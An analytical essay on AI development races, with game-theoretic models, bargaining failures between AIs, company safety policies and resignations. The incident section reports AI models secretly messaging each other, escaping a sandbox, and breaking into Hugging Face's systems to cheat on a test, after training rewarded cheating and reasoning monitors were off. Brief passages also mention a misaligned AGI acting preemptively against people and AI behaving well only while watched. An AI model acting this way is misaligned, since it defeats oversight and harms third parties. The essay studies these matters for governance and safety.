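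Some people support a single project because they believe one is inevitable and want to shape it early. Forethought disagrees that one is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and still cover their costs. Rules could also limit the leader's advantage, for instance by requiring it to sell competitors the weights of somewhat weaker models.

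Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is much larger than the difference between one project and several. The good versions of both need a competent government. A government that regulates companies badly would probably also run a monopoly badly, and the monopoly's mistakes would be harder to escape.

### When separately built AIs bargain

Forethought's comparison leaves out the danger of conflict between aligned AIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that two such AIs may fail to strike a bargain, and that the result could be as bad as human extinction. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war even though both regarded it as a catastrophe. The article argues that making Kennedy and Khrushchev superintelligent would not have guaranteed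 peace.

Negotiations can fail because the two sides disagree about what is fair. Suppose two AIs, A and B, dispute 100 units of resources, and a war would leave each with 10. A thinks each side's share should match what it invested, which would give A 70 and B 30. B thinks only an equal split is fair and refuses anything below 45. A offers 30, B refuses, and they fight. Either division would have left both better off than the war did.

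A commitment to reject unfair offers protects an AI from exploitation, even though B's refusal looks foolish. An AI known to accept anything better than war would receive offers of 11. An AI could acquire such a commitment by learning what works in training or by imitating people, or its developer could install one to strengthen its bargaining position.

A second cause is disagreement about whether a threat is serious. Suppose A will attack unless B accepts 30. If B refuses, it gets 50 if A is bluffing and 10 if A is serious, so B will prefer to refuse if it thinks the chance of a bluff is above 50 percent. If B trained against opponents that usually bluffed, it might put that chance at 80 percent and expect 42 from refusing. But A is serious, so it attacks and B gets 10. Both AIs reasoned correctly from their own beliefs, and rationality alone doesn't determine which beliefs they should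 start with.

Separate development makes both problems more likely, because an AI learns to bargain with the partners it meets in training. People seem to show a similar pattern. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Average offers are usually between 42 and 48 percent among Western university students, but ranged from 25 to 57 percent across fifteen small-scale societies. Most studies that pair players from different cultures find that they cooperate less than players from the same culture. Distrust of strangers could also explain this finding, and the Center on Long-Term Risk treats it as weak evidence.

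Even very intelligent AIs could fail to agree on a fair bargaining procedure. Any procedure will favour one side, so choosing one requires another bargain, which can fail for the same reasons. Fighting a limited war and then returning to negotiations might work, unless the AIs' weapons were too destructive or their commitments impossible to revoke.

The article concludes that developers should deal with the problem before their AIs have to. Developers know little about which arrangement would favour whom, so they have less to argue over. They could train their systems to bargain in compatible ways, or build one system together. A joint system would remove the bargaining between AIs, but the developers would still have to agree on what it should do. Compatible training is probably easier to arrange, and neither side would gain by abandoning it. The article cautiously prefers the joint system,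 especially in a close race.

This argument for one project has merit, but it is theoretical and applies more to some rivals than to others. Two companies in the same country can take a dispute to court, but two states with AI-designed weapons cannot rely on a court to settle theirs. The AIs may also be similar. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes AGI as a possible "state of affairs", an economy of many specialised agents. In its account, these agents might be copies of a single base model, which would reduce the misalignment among them.

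Rivalry between AIs adds another danger if they are misaligned. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) suggests that a misaligned AGI might move against people early to get ahead of a competing AGI. People fighting over control of a fairly well-aligned system might also push it into conflict with some of those people. The paper presents instability among several AGIs as a conjecture and leaves the formal analysis to future work.

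### The beliefs behind the disagreement

How hard alignment is matters most. A dictator can use an AI only if the AI obeys, so the more likely it is that AI escapes everyone's control, the less it matters who would have controlled it. Suppose that merging all the projects would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth. Suppose also that, if people did stay in control, the chance of a permanent dictatorship would be 15 percent with one project and 5 percent with several. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people who agree about politics can disagree about merging:

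| Takeover risk with several projects | Total risk with one project | Total risk with several |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 22 percent | 15 percent |
| 60 percent | 56 percent | 62 percent |

The optimist in the first row should prefer several projects, and the pessimist in the second should prefer one. Researchers are far from agreeing on which row is closer to the truth. Roussel and colleagues cite data from over 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent of whom see at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome such as permanent loss of human control.

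Pessimism about alignment isn't enough to justify merging, however. If a merger did nothing to reduce the takeover risk, the pessimist's total with one project would rise to 66 percent, and several projects would be better. Supporters of a single project must therefore also believe that it would slow the race. Whether it would depends heavily on China. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence now, but think it may feel forced to if it believes that the United States is. A single Western project designed to win could therefore provoke China into racing.

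The disagreement also depends on how far anyone can trust or restrain the leader. If safeguards could bring the chance of dictatorship under one project below about 7 percent, even the optimist should support a merger. But nobody has yet shown that safeguards would bind a project that had the only AGI. Until somebody does, several well-regulated projects look like the safer choice for anyone who thinks alignment will probably succeed or doubts that a merger would slow China down.

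## Why would a developer cut corners when a disaster would hurt it too?

Keeping several projects is much less attractive if they race each other into a disaster. Fear of that disaster may not be enough to prevent the race, even though an AI that escaped control would ruin its own developer along with everyone else. A developer's care protects it only if it finishes first, because otherwise it has to live with whatever the winner built. Taking care also makes it less likely to finish first.

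The builders of the atomic bomb faced this problem. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how the physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the American government to delay. Calculations showed this was improbable, but he and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. The project continued partly because the government did not know how much progress Germany had made towards a bomb.

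### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) reduced the problem to a simple model that several later models extend. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so adding a unit of safety sets a team back as much as losing a unit of capability. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

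A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster, whoever caused it. Here *e* measures how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the follower must choose a level just below *s* − *D*. It then wins and expects about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is better for the follower if

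*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

Choosing a safety level above *D*/*e* gives the follower a reason to overtake the leader. The leader therefore chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D* is at least *e*.

If *D* = 0.2, *e* = 0.5 and both teams start with complete safety, the leader wins and gets 1, while the follower gets 0.5. If the follower cuts its safety to just under 0.8, it wins and expects almost 0.8. The leader can then retake the lead with a slight cut of its own, and the follower responds by cutting a little more. This continues until the leader is at 0.4 and the follower at 0.2. They stop there because the follower now expects 0.2 whether it wins or loses.

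The probability of disaster is then 0.6. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2, compared with 1 and 0.5 if both had remained completely careful. If losing matters more to them, so that *e* = 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 0.8.

Both teams judge the danger correctly in this example. The follower loses, but its willingness to take more risk keeps the leader from being more careful. A larger lead would reduce the danger. With *D* = 0.4 and *e* = 0.5, the probability of disaster is only 0.2, which supports the hope that a leader could use its lead to improve safety. If the teams are exactly level, however, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain. It is hard to believe real developers would behave this way, and the result comes from assuming that the tiniest advantage decides the race.

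### More teams and more information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The higher *μ* is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners. They compare three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and everyone knows everyone's.

With no information, each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*μ*. Winning is worth *es* more to it than losing, so the expected gain is *esx*/*μ*. The expected loss is *x*/*n*, from the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

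With *μ* = 2, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody knows any capability** | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| **Each team knows its own** | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| **Everyone knows everyone's** | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

The more teams mind losing, the more dangerous the race becomes in every situation the paper considers. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous too. However, when *μ* = 5, *e* = 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the probability of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. This is because only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and a weak team rarely wins a five-team race.

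Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the number of teams by encouraging them to merge. But the effect depends on who merges, because a merger also changes the gaps between teams. Suppose a leader is 0.4 ahead of two followers, everyone knows it, and *e* = 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. If the followers merge and narrow the gap to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2.

More surprisingly, information about capabilities can lead teams to take more risks. A team that doesn't know where it stands might already be winning, so it has something to lose by taking risks. Once it learns that it is weak, it has much less to lose. When every team's capability is public, close rivals can see that they are close, and the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead.

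If teams know only their own capabilities, a dangerous outcome requires all *n* of them to be weak, and the chance of that falls roughly as 1/*μ*^*n*. If everything is public, it requires only that the top two be close, and the chance of that falls as 1/*μ*. When skill matters a lot, public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge. When skill matters little and teams don't mind losing very much, private knowledge can be more dangerous. For example, with two teams and *μ* and *e* both at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent if everything is public.

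In this model, the risk of disaster is never higher when developers know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals' than when they know more. "Racing to the Precipice" (2013) described AI researchers as close to that state of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Developers no longer have that protection, because public tests now rank their models within days of release.

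### What luck changes

Emery-Xu and colleagues generalise the model by letting a weaker team win by luck. They add a number for how decisive a lead is. At zero, every team is equally likely to win, regardless of performance. As the number grows, the race approaches the original model, in which the team with the best score always wins.

Luck makes cutting corners less worthwhile, because a team that gives up safety may lose anyway. It also removes the original model's implausible result that evenly matched teams abandon safety altogether. In the generalised model, two such teams choose a safety level of *s* = 2/(*me*), where *m* is the decisiveness, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *m* = 6, a team with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time. If *e* is 0.5, evenly matched teams then choose a safety level of about 0.67, which falls to 0.2 at *m*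 = 20.

The result about information changes more. Unless the race is highly decisive, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, because weak teams can see that cutting corners wouldn't put them in the lead. In the main simulation, the safer option switches at *m* = 6. So the claim that teams should hide their progress from each other holds only for decisive races between rivals that badly want to win.

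Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on all sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and they spent far more to speed up the work. By the same reasoning, an AI race would be decisive if each model improved predictably on the last.

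The paper's best example of dangerous ignorance is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme, hoping that the United States would give up. Instead, the United States built missiles quickly because American officers believed they were far behind. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had about 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The paper suggests that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. As a counterexample, it notes that the very public launch of Sputnik set off the space race. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it.

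### When regulation helps and when it harms

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulate developers who copy whichever behaviour earns more and occasionally try something else, rather than assuming that developers calculate their best move. The race has many steps, with some income at each and a large prize at the end. Unsafe developers save the cost of precautions and move *v* times as fast as safe ones, but with probability *p* a setback destroys everything they have earned. If inspectors catch them, they also lose their income for that step.

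When the final prize is close and much larger than the income along the way, speed matters most. A safe developer earns 1 unit when it shares the prize with another safe developer, and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns 2*v*(1 − *p*) against a safe one, because it takes the whole prize sooner, and *v*(1 − *p*) against another unsafe one.

If everyone is safe, each earns 1, and if nobody is, each earns *v*(1 − *p*). Safety is therefore better for the group when *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*. But developers copy what does well against the mixture of rivals they meet. Against an even mixture, safety earns more only if 1 is greater than 3*v*(1 − *p*), so *p* has to be above 1 − 1/(3*v*). If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, there are three cases:

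| Probability of a setback | Better for the developers as a group | What spreads by copying | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Unnecessary |

Adding developers widens the middle range of risks, where rules are useful, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer who then wins.

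When the prize is so distant that income at each step matters more than winning, safe behaviour often spreads by itself, and strict monitoring can do harm. Suppose developers compete in pairs for an income of 4 at each step, precautions cost each developer 1, inspectors catch unsafe work 60 percent of the time and the probability of a setback is 10 percent. Developers earn 1 per step if all are safe and about 1.15 if none are. They still become safe, because a developer that is caught loses its income to its safe rival. Without inspections, they would all become unsafe and earn 1.8 per step.

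These results need a large qualification when applied to AGI, because they count harm only as lower earnings for developers. Han and colleagues also tried spreading the damage among everyone in the race, and the results for a close prize stayed the same, but that version still leaves out people outside the race. Suppose a disaster also causes outsiders losses worth nine times what the developers would earn in a safe race. Safety then becomes better overall once the probability of disaster exceeds about 5 percent, instead of the original 33 percent, and the range in which regulation does harm nearly disappears.

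### A few influential developers

In that model, every developer competes with all the others and can copy any of them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same game on networks where developers compete with and copy only their neighbours. It keeps two fixed strategies, always safe and always unsafe.

Limiting contact between developers barely changes the results when they all have the same number of neighbours, as on a square grid. But when a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour becomes much less common in races for a close prize. Rules are then needed over a smaller range of risks, though some dangerous cases remain.

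In further simulations, the best-connected developers always acted safely, however much they lost by it. Others copied them, so a small number of these developers greatly reduced unsafe behaviour. When the prize was distant, making just the best-connected developer in a thousand permanently safe was enough to convert nearly the whole population in most runs. This happened even where the group would have earned more by taking risks.

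Regulators may need to persuade more than one or two leading companies, because the result depends on two features of the simulation. First, well-connected developers add up their earnings from all their races, which makes them look successful and worth copying. Dividing earnings by the number of connections almost eliminated the benefit. Second, the simulation has hundreds of developers gradually imitating one another, whereas only a handful of companies are at the AI frontier. A company that became safe and fell behind might attract no imitators before the race ended.

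### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

In all these models, greater danger discourages risk-taking to some extent. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the prospect of a disaster that would hurt everyone may not discourage it at all.

Two players are each able to deploy an AGI. The first to do so pays a cost *I* and, with probability *a*, gets an aligned AGI worth *V*. If it isn't aligned, both players lose *H*. With nothing left for the player who comes second, their expected payoffs are:

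- moving first: *aV* − (1 − *a*)*H* − *I*
- moving second: −(1 − *a*)*H*

The loss from disaster is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Moving first is better whenever *aV* is greater than *I*, however large *H* is.

Suppose the AGI has a 0.5 probability of being aligned, deploying it costs 10, and a disaster costs each player 100. If the AGI is worth 60, the first mover's expected payoff is −30 and the second mover's is −50. Both players therefore want to be first, even though both would do better if nobody deployed. This happens whenever the AGI is worth between 20, above which moving first is better than moving second, and 120, above which moving first is better than nobody deploying. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the cost of disaster doubles to 200, the range extends from 20 to 220, so a worse disaster widens the range in which players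 deploy at an expected loss.

A nuclear stand-off works differently because a state that doesn't strike can remain safe. The damage a war would do is then a reason to wait rather than strike, so the prospect of a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

The problem gets worse when a player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If a player thinks its AGI would be aligned with probability 0.5 but its rival's only with probability 0.4, deploying first prevents an expected loss of 10. In the example this cancels the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy an AGI of any positive value. Each player can believe this about the other. By the same formula, a player that trusted its rival's safety work more than its own would have some reason to let the rival go first.

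This argument is weak because it compares only moving first with moving second, and a player faces that choice only if it is sure that somebody will move. If neither deploys, both get 0. A player that expects its rival to wait therefore compares −30 with 0, and the full harm of a disaster counts against deploying. The example is a stag hunt in which each player expects the other to deploy.

Tan states this assumption openly, and treats the rival's acceleration as the default because the race is already under way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to taking a rival's behaviour as given, because racing makes the rival more likely to race too. The model explains why warnings about catastrophe may fail to slow two developers that have lost hope of restraint. But it gives no reason to think that warnings are useless before then, or that a frightening accident couldn't restore that hope.

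Sharing the AGI's value would help even on Tan's assumptions. In the example, promising the second mover about 45 percent of it would remove the incentive to deploy too early, counting both players' losses. A deposit that the first mover would forfeit by deploying without a safety certificate could do the same, but it would have to be twice each player's loss from the disaster. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much and that smaller deposits would only narrow the dangerous range.

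### If there is more than one winner

The least realistic assumption these models share is that only the winner gets a prize, since AI companies that trail the leader still earn money. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a consolation prize lowers *e*. If the loser receives a third of the total, *e* is 0.5. Raising the loser's share to 43 percent lowers *e* to 0.25 and, with a lead of 0.2, cuts the probability of disaster from 60 percent to 20 percent. In this model, the version with luck, and Tan's model, developers take more care when losing matters less to them.

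If several developers can build dangerous systems, the loser's mistakes matter too. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race in which both sides' safety levels affect the risk, and find that each side takes less care than when only the winner's level matters. Each developer still bears the full burden of its own precautions, but more of the benefit goes to others. In their simulations, the race becomes steadily more dangerous as the loser's share of responsibility for safety grows towards half.

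The advantage of a large lead is less certain. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. But according to earlier work that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, a wider gap can make a race riskier when hostility is strong. That is the opposite of what the simple formula *s* = *D*/*e* implies, and it counts against relying on one developer or country to get far ahead and then slow down.

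### If safety is more than a cost

Safety work sometimes slows a developer down less than the original model assumes. If each unit of safety reduces performance by only *k* units, the follower has to give up *D*/*k* of safety to overtake, so the leader can maintain a safety level of *D*/(*ke*). With *D* = 0.2, *e* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.5, that level is 0.8, and the probability of disaster falls from 60 percent in the original model to 20 percent. If safety doesn't reduce performance at all, developers have no reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend steering research towards kinds of AI where taking risks gains little.

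Competition for customers also gives developers a selfish reason to fix faults that customers notice. It gives them much less reason to fix a system that behaves well while people are watching and becomes dangerous only when it is more powerful. The models' prediction of corner-cutting therefore applies best to the dangers that are hardest to see, which are also the most likely to end in a loss of control.

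### If developers can change course

Real developers make many decisions and can react to each other. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race over repeated rounds. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which had language models play the same kind of game, describes the rules. A safe move costs money and advances a company by 1. An unsafe move advances it by 1.5 and adds to its risk of a setback, which can hit only whoever is ahead. These rules give a player who is behind good reason to gamble, so the result shows that people notice the incentive, but not what companies would do with far more at stake.

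Fudenberg and Koh's model goes furthest in relaxing the assumption that each firm makes a single decision, because its two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, measured as a fraction of top development speed. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

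If the firms start level with safety research, they cannot sustain a slower pace when the danger from racing is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Above (1 − *g*)*α*, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety research moving at half the top speed (*g* = 0.5), these thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at nine tenths of the top speed (*g* = 0.9), they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint possible at lower levels of danger because a firm that waits for it gives up less growth.

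Danger deters racing here but not in Tan's model because waiting achieves more here. A leader that slows to the pace of safety research removes the risk for as long as its rival remains behind, whereas in Tan's model the rival deploys at once. So the claim that the size of a shared disaster doesn't matter is wrong when a pause can provide some safety. But rational developers may still race at a risk they would all rather avoid in the range between the two thresholds.

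One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how small the temptation can be in that range. A firm with a slight lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will race whatever happens, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448, about 1.5 percent more, so the leader races. If it expected the rival to slow down too after catching up, the leader would do better to slow down first.

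## Do AI companies cut corners when they compete?

Competition has changed what AI companies promise about safety, and Anthropic has said so openly. Outsiders rarely see how a company decides what to test, so it is harder to establish whether competition has also made the companies' safety work worse. Some former employees say it has, but the most serious accident so far has no proven link to haste.

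### Promises that depend on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised that, whatever its rivals did, it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). If the safeguards weren't ready, it would have to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

The company then rewrote the policy. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends safety standards for the whole industry but states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor quotes an executive saying more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors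 are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay cover models that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and these promises depend on what its competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
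| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

Anthropic announced in autumn 2026 that it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Yet neither of its firm promises to delay seems to apply, because the leading companies are too close together for the first and the second requires strong evidence about every competitor. This is how a cautious player would behave in a stag hunt, taking care as long as everyone else does, but it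 means a single secretive rival can release Anthropic from its promise.

OpenAI has a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may change.

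OpenAI's reasoning works better for some dangers than for others. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, a second model with equally weak safeguards may add little risk. But a second model that might escape human control adds a danger of its own.

Neither clause proves that a company has cut corners. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it said that no careful developer had yet had to pause while careless ones moved ahead. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders still concluded the company had broken its word. Anthropic's statement and the outsiders' conclusion can both be true, because a company can withdraw a promise without immediately changing what it does.

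### Shorter testing

Reliable figures on testing times are scarce. The Decoder mentions reports from early 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff in July 2026 that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles "have come down greatly".

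A shorter review can be just as thorough if software does more of the work, or if each model differs only slightly from the last. But if a company triples its releases with the same safety staff, each model gets a third as much of their time, and automation has to make up the difference. Faster releases aren't clear evidence of competitive pressure either, because AI now speeds up AI research, and a developer with no rivals would probably release models more often too.

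### What former employees say

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote, accusing both of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he also said the two companies were focused on beating each other.

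David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

OpenAI has faced this complaint before. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on aligning superintelligence, but it dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Next Web lists two more safety teams that OpenAI had closed by February 2026.

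Coxon had little to gain financially from his accusation. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. People who resign in protest are not typical employees, but those who stay often own shares, which gives them a reason to disagree. The main limitation of Coxon's testimony is that it concerns the companies' general direction, and a researcher can be right that a company is moving too fast without knowing of any test it skipped.

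Anthropic's chief executive accepts part of the criticism. Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can make AI's risks more acute. But neither he nor the rivals who backed his call for pacing admitted that their own companies had cut corners.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, to look for answers to the test.

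OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to several of the company's own failures. Training had rewarded a model for increasingly elaborate cheating. Many of the test's tasks may have been impossible, and the models rarely gave up. OpenAI had also left off safeguards it uses on released products, including monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

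There had been warnings. One team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the models' activity crashed an internal server, but the people who repaired it didn't understand what the messages meant. Testing resumed, and by July 8 the models were back on the internet.

OpenAI's account mentions neither haste nor competition, although this could look like a company in too much of a hurry to stop and investigate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the monitors weren't running because the company had underestimated the model, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

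METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out a narrow independent investigation. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand how the models had behaved, according to their statement in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concentrated on July 7 to 13, a period defined by OpenAI, as Greenblatt, one of the three, notes. Studying the models' behaviour in one week could not establish why managers had left the monitors off, so the investigation neither supports nor rules out haste as a cause.

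The computing power that monitoring requires gives a rough idea of how strong the temptation to skip it was. OpenAI's new system adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. If it covered all research, the same chips would do about 17 percent less research. In the model of AI research that Tadepalli used, progress would then slow by about 8 percent, which a company in a close race might want to avoid. But monitoring only these tests would have taken far less computing power, so saving it is a weak explanation for leaving them unmonitored. Pachocki's explanation is more plausible. Competition may still have left people too busy to follow up the warnings in May, though that is a guess.

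Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Shared commercial pressure could explain this, but so could every company's poor understanding of a new technology.

### When companies hold back

Both companies have also slowed down, somewhat to their own disadvantage. After the incident, OpenAI paused training for about two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. When early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might be capable of critically dangerous cyberattacks, OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber capabilities to selected testers, as Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

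In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January to improve their security and alignment. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and began moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. It also decided to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones.

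According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic's delay followed no incident, whereas OpenAI had acted after an embarrassing break-in. The six-week delay is also long enough to matter. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a rival improving at that rate would extend its models' time horizon by about 30 percent in that time. The delay came nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, so the weaker policy did not stop the company from being careful.

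*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, but if markets reward caution, then caution costs a company less than most models of racing assume.

However, Anthropic and OpenAI made these decisions while they were tied for the lead. Players in the *Falling Behind* race experiment took more risks when they trailed, so a leader's restraint is weak evidence of how it would behave after losing the lead. The result is also a reason to watch the developers that are behind.

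### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can damage safety but can also improve it, through what he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains that a careful company can publish safety methods that others can use, and that its reputation attracts staff whom its rivals also want. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

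The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's recollection, though some public events fit it. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, and most of OpenAI's framework dates from that December. When Amodei offered outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic in September 2026, Altman promised something similar almost immediately.

But if rivals copy Anthropic when it raises its standards, they may also do so when it lowers them. Mowshowitz describes outsiders asking why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

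Amodei also admits that a company has the most influence when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field. This makes the thesis difficult to test. Anthropic can defend almost any new model as a way to stay influential, and nobody can observe how careful its rivals would have been if it had never existed.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that voluntary standards will last. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison with banking, where supervisors work inside the banks they oversee, because the law requires banks to admit supervisors and banks face heavy fines for misconduct.

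### How to tell pressure from error

Comparing testing times with rivals' release dates would help show whether competition leads companies to cut corners. Companies know how long they tested each model, and rivals' release dates are public. If competition shortens testing, it should be shorter just after a rival has released a better model. Lapses caused by ordinary mistakes would not be linked to rivals' releases. The comparison would need to cover models of similar size and risk, because a company might respond to a rival with a minor update that needs less testing anyway.

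The best evidence of what caused a particular accident would be messages written before it. Somebody may have proposed the missing safeguard and been told why it would be left out. "We would lose two weeks to Google" would indicate competitive pressure, while "the model isn't capable of that" would indicate a misjudgment. Pachocki's explanation points to a misjudgment, but he gave it after the accident.

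Even these messages could mislead investigators, because rushed people make more honest mistakes and are quicker to believe that a model is harmless. Investigators would therefore also need to compare how often things go wrong in rushed and unrushed projects within the same company.

Embedded evaluators are independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company. They could collect this evidence as the company makes decisions, but they would need to see schedules and managers' messages as well as the models. Karpf expects that evaluators paid much less than the staff around them would end up applying for jobs at the company, which would give them a reason not to examine it too closely.

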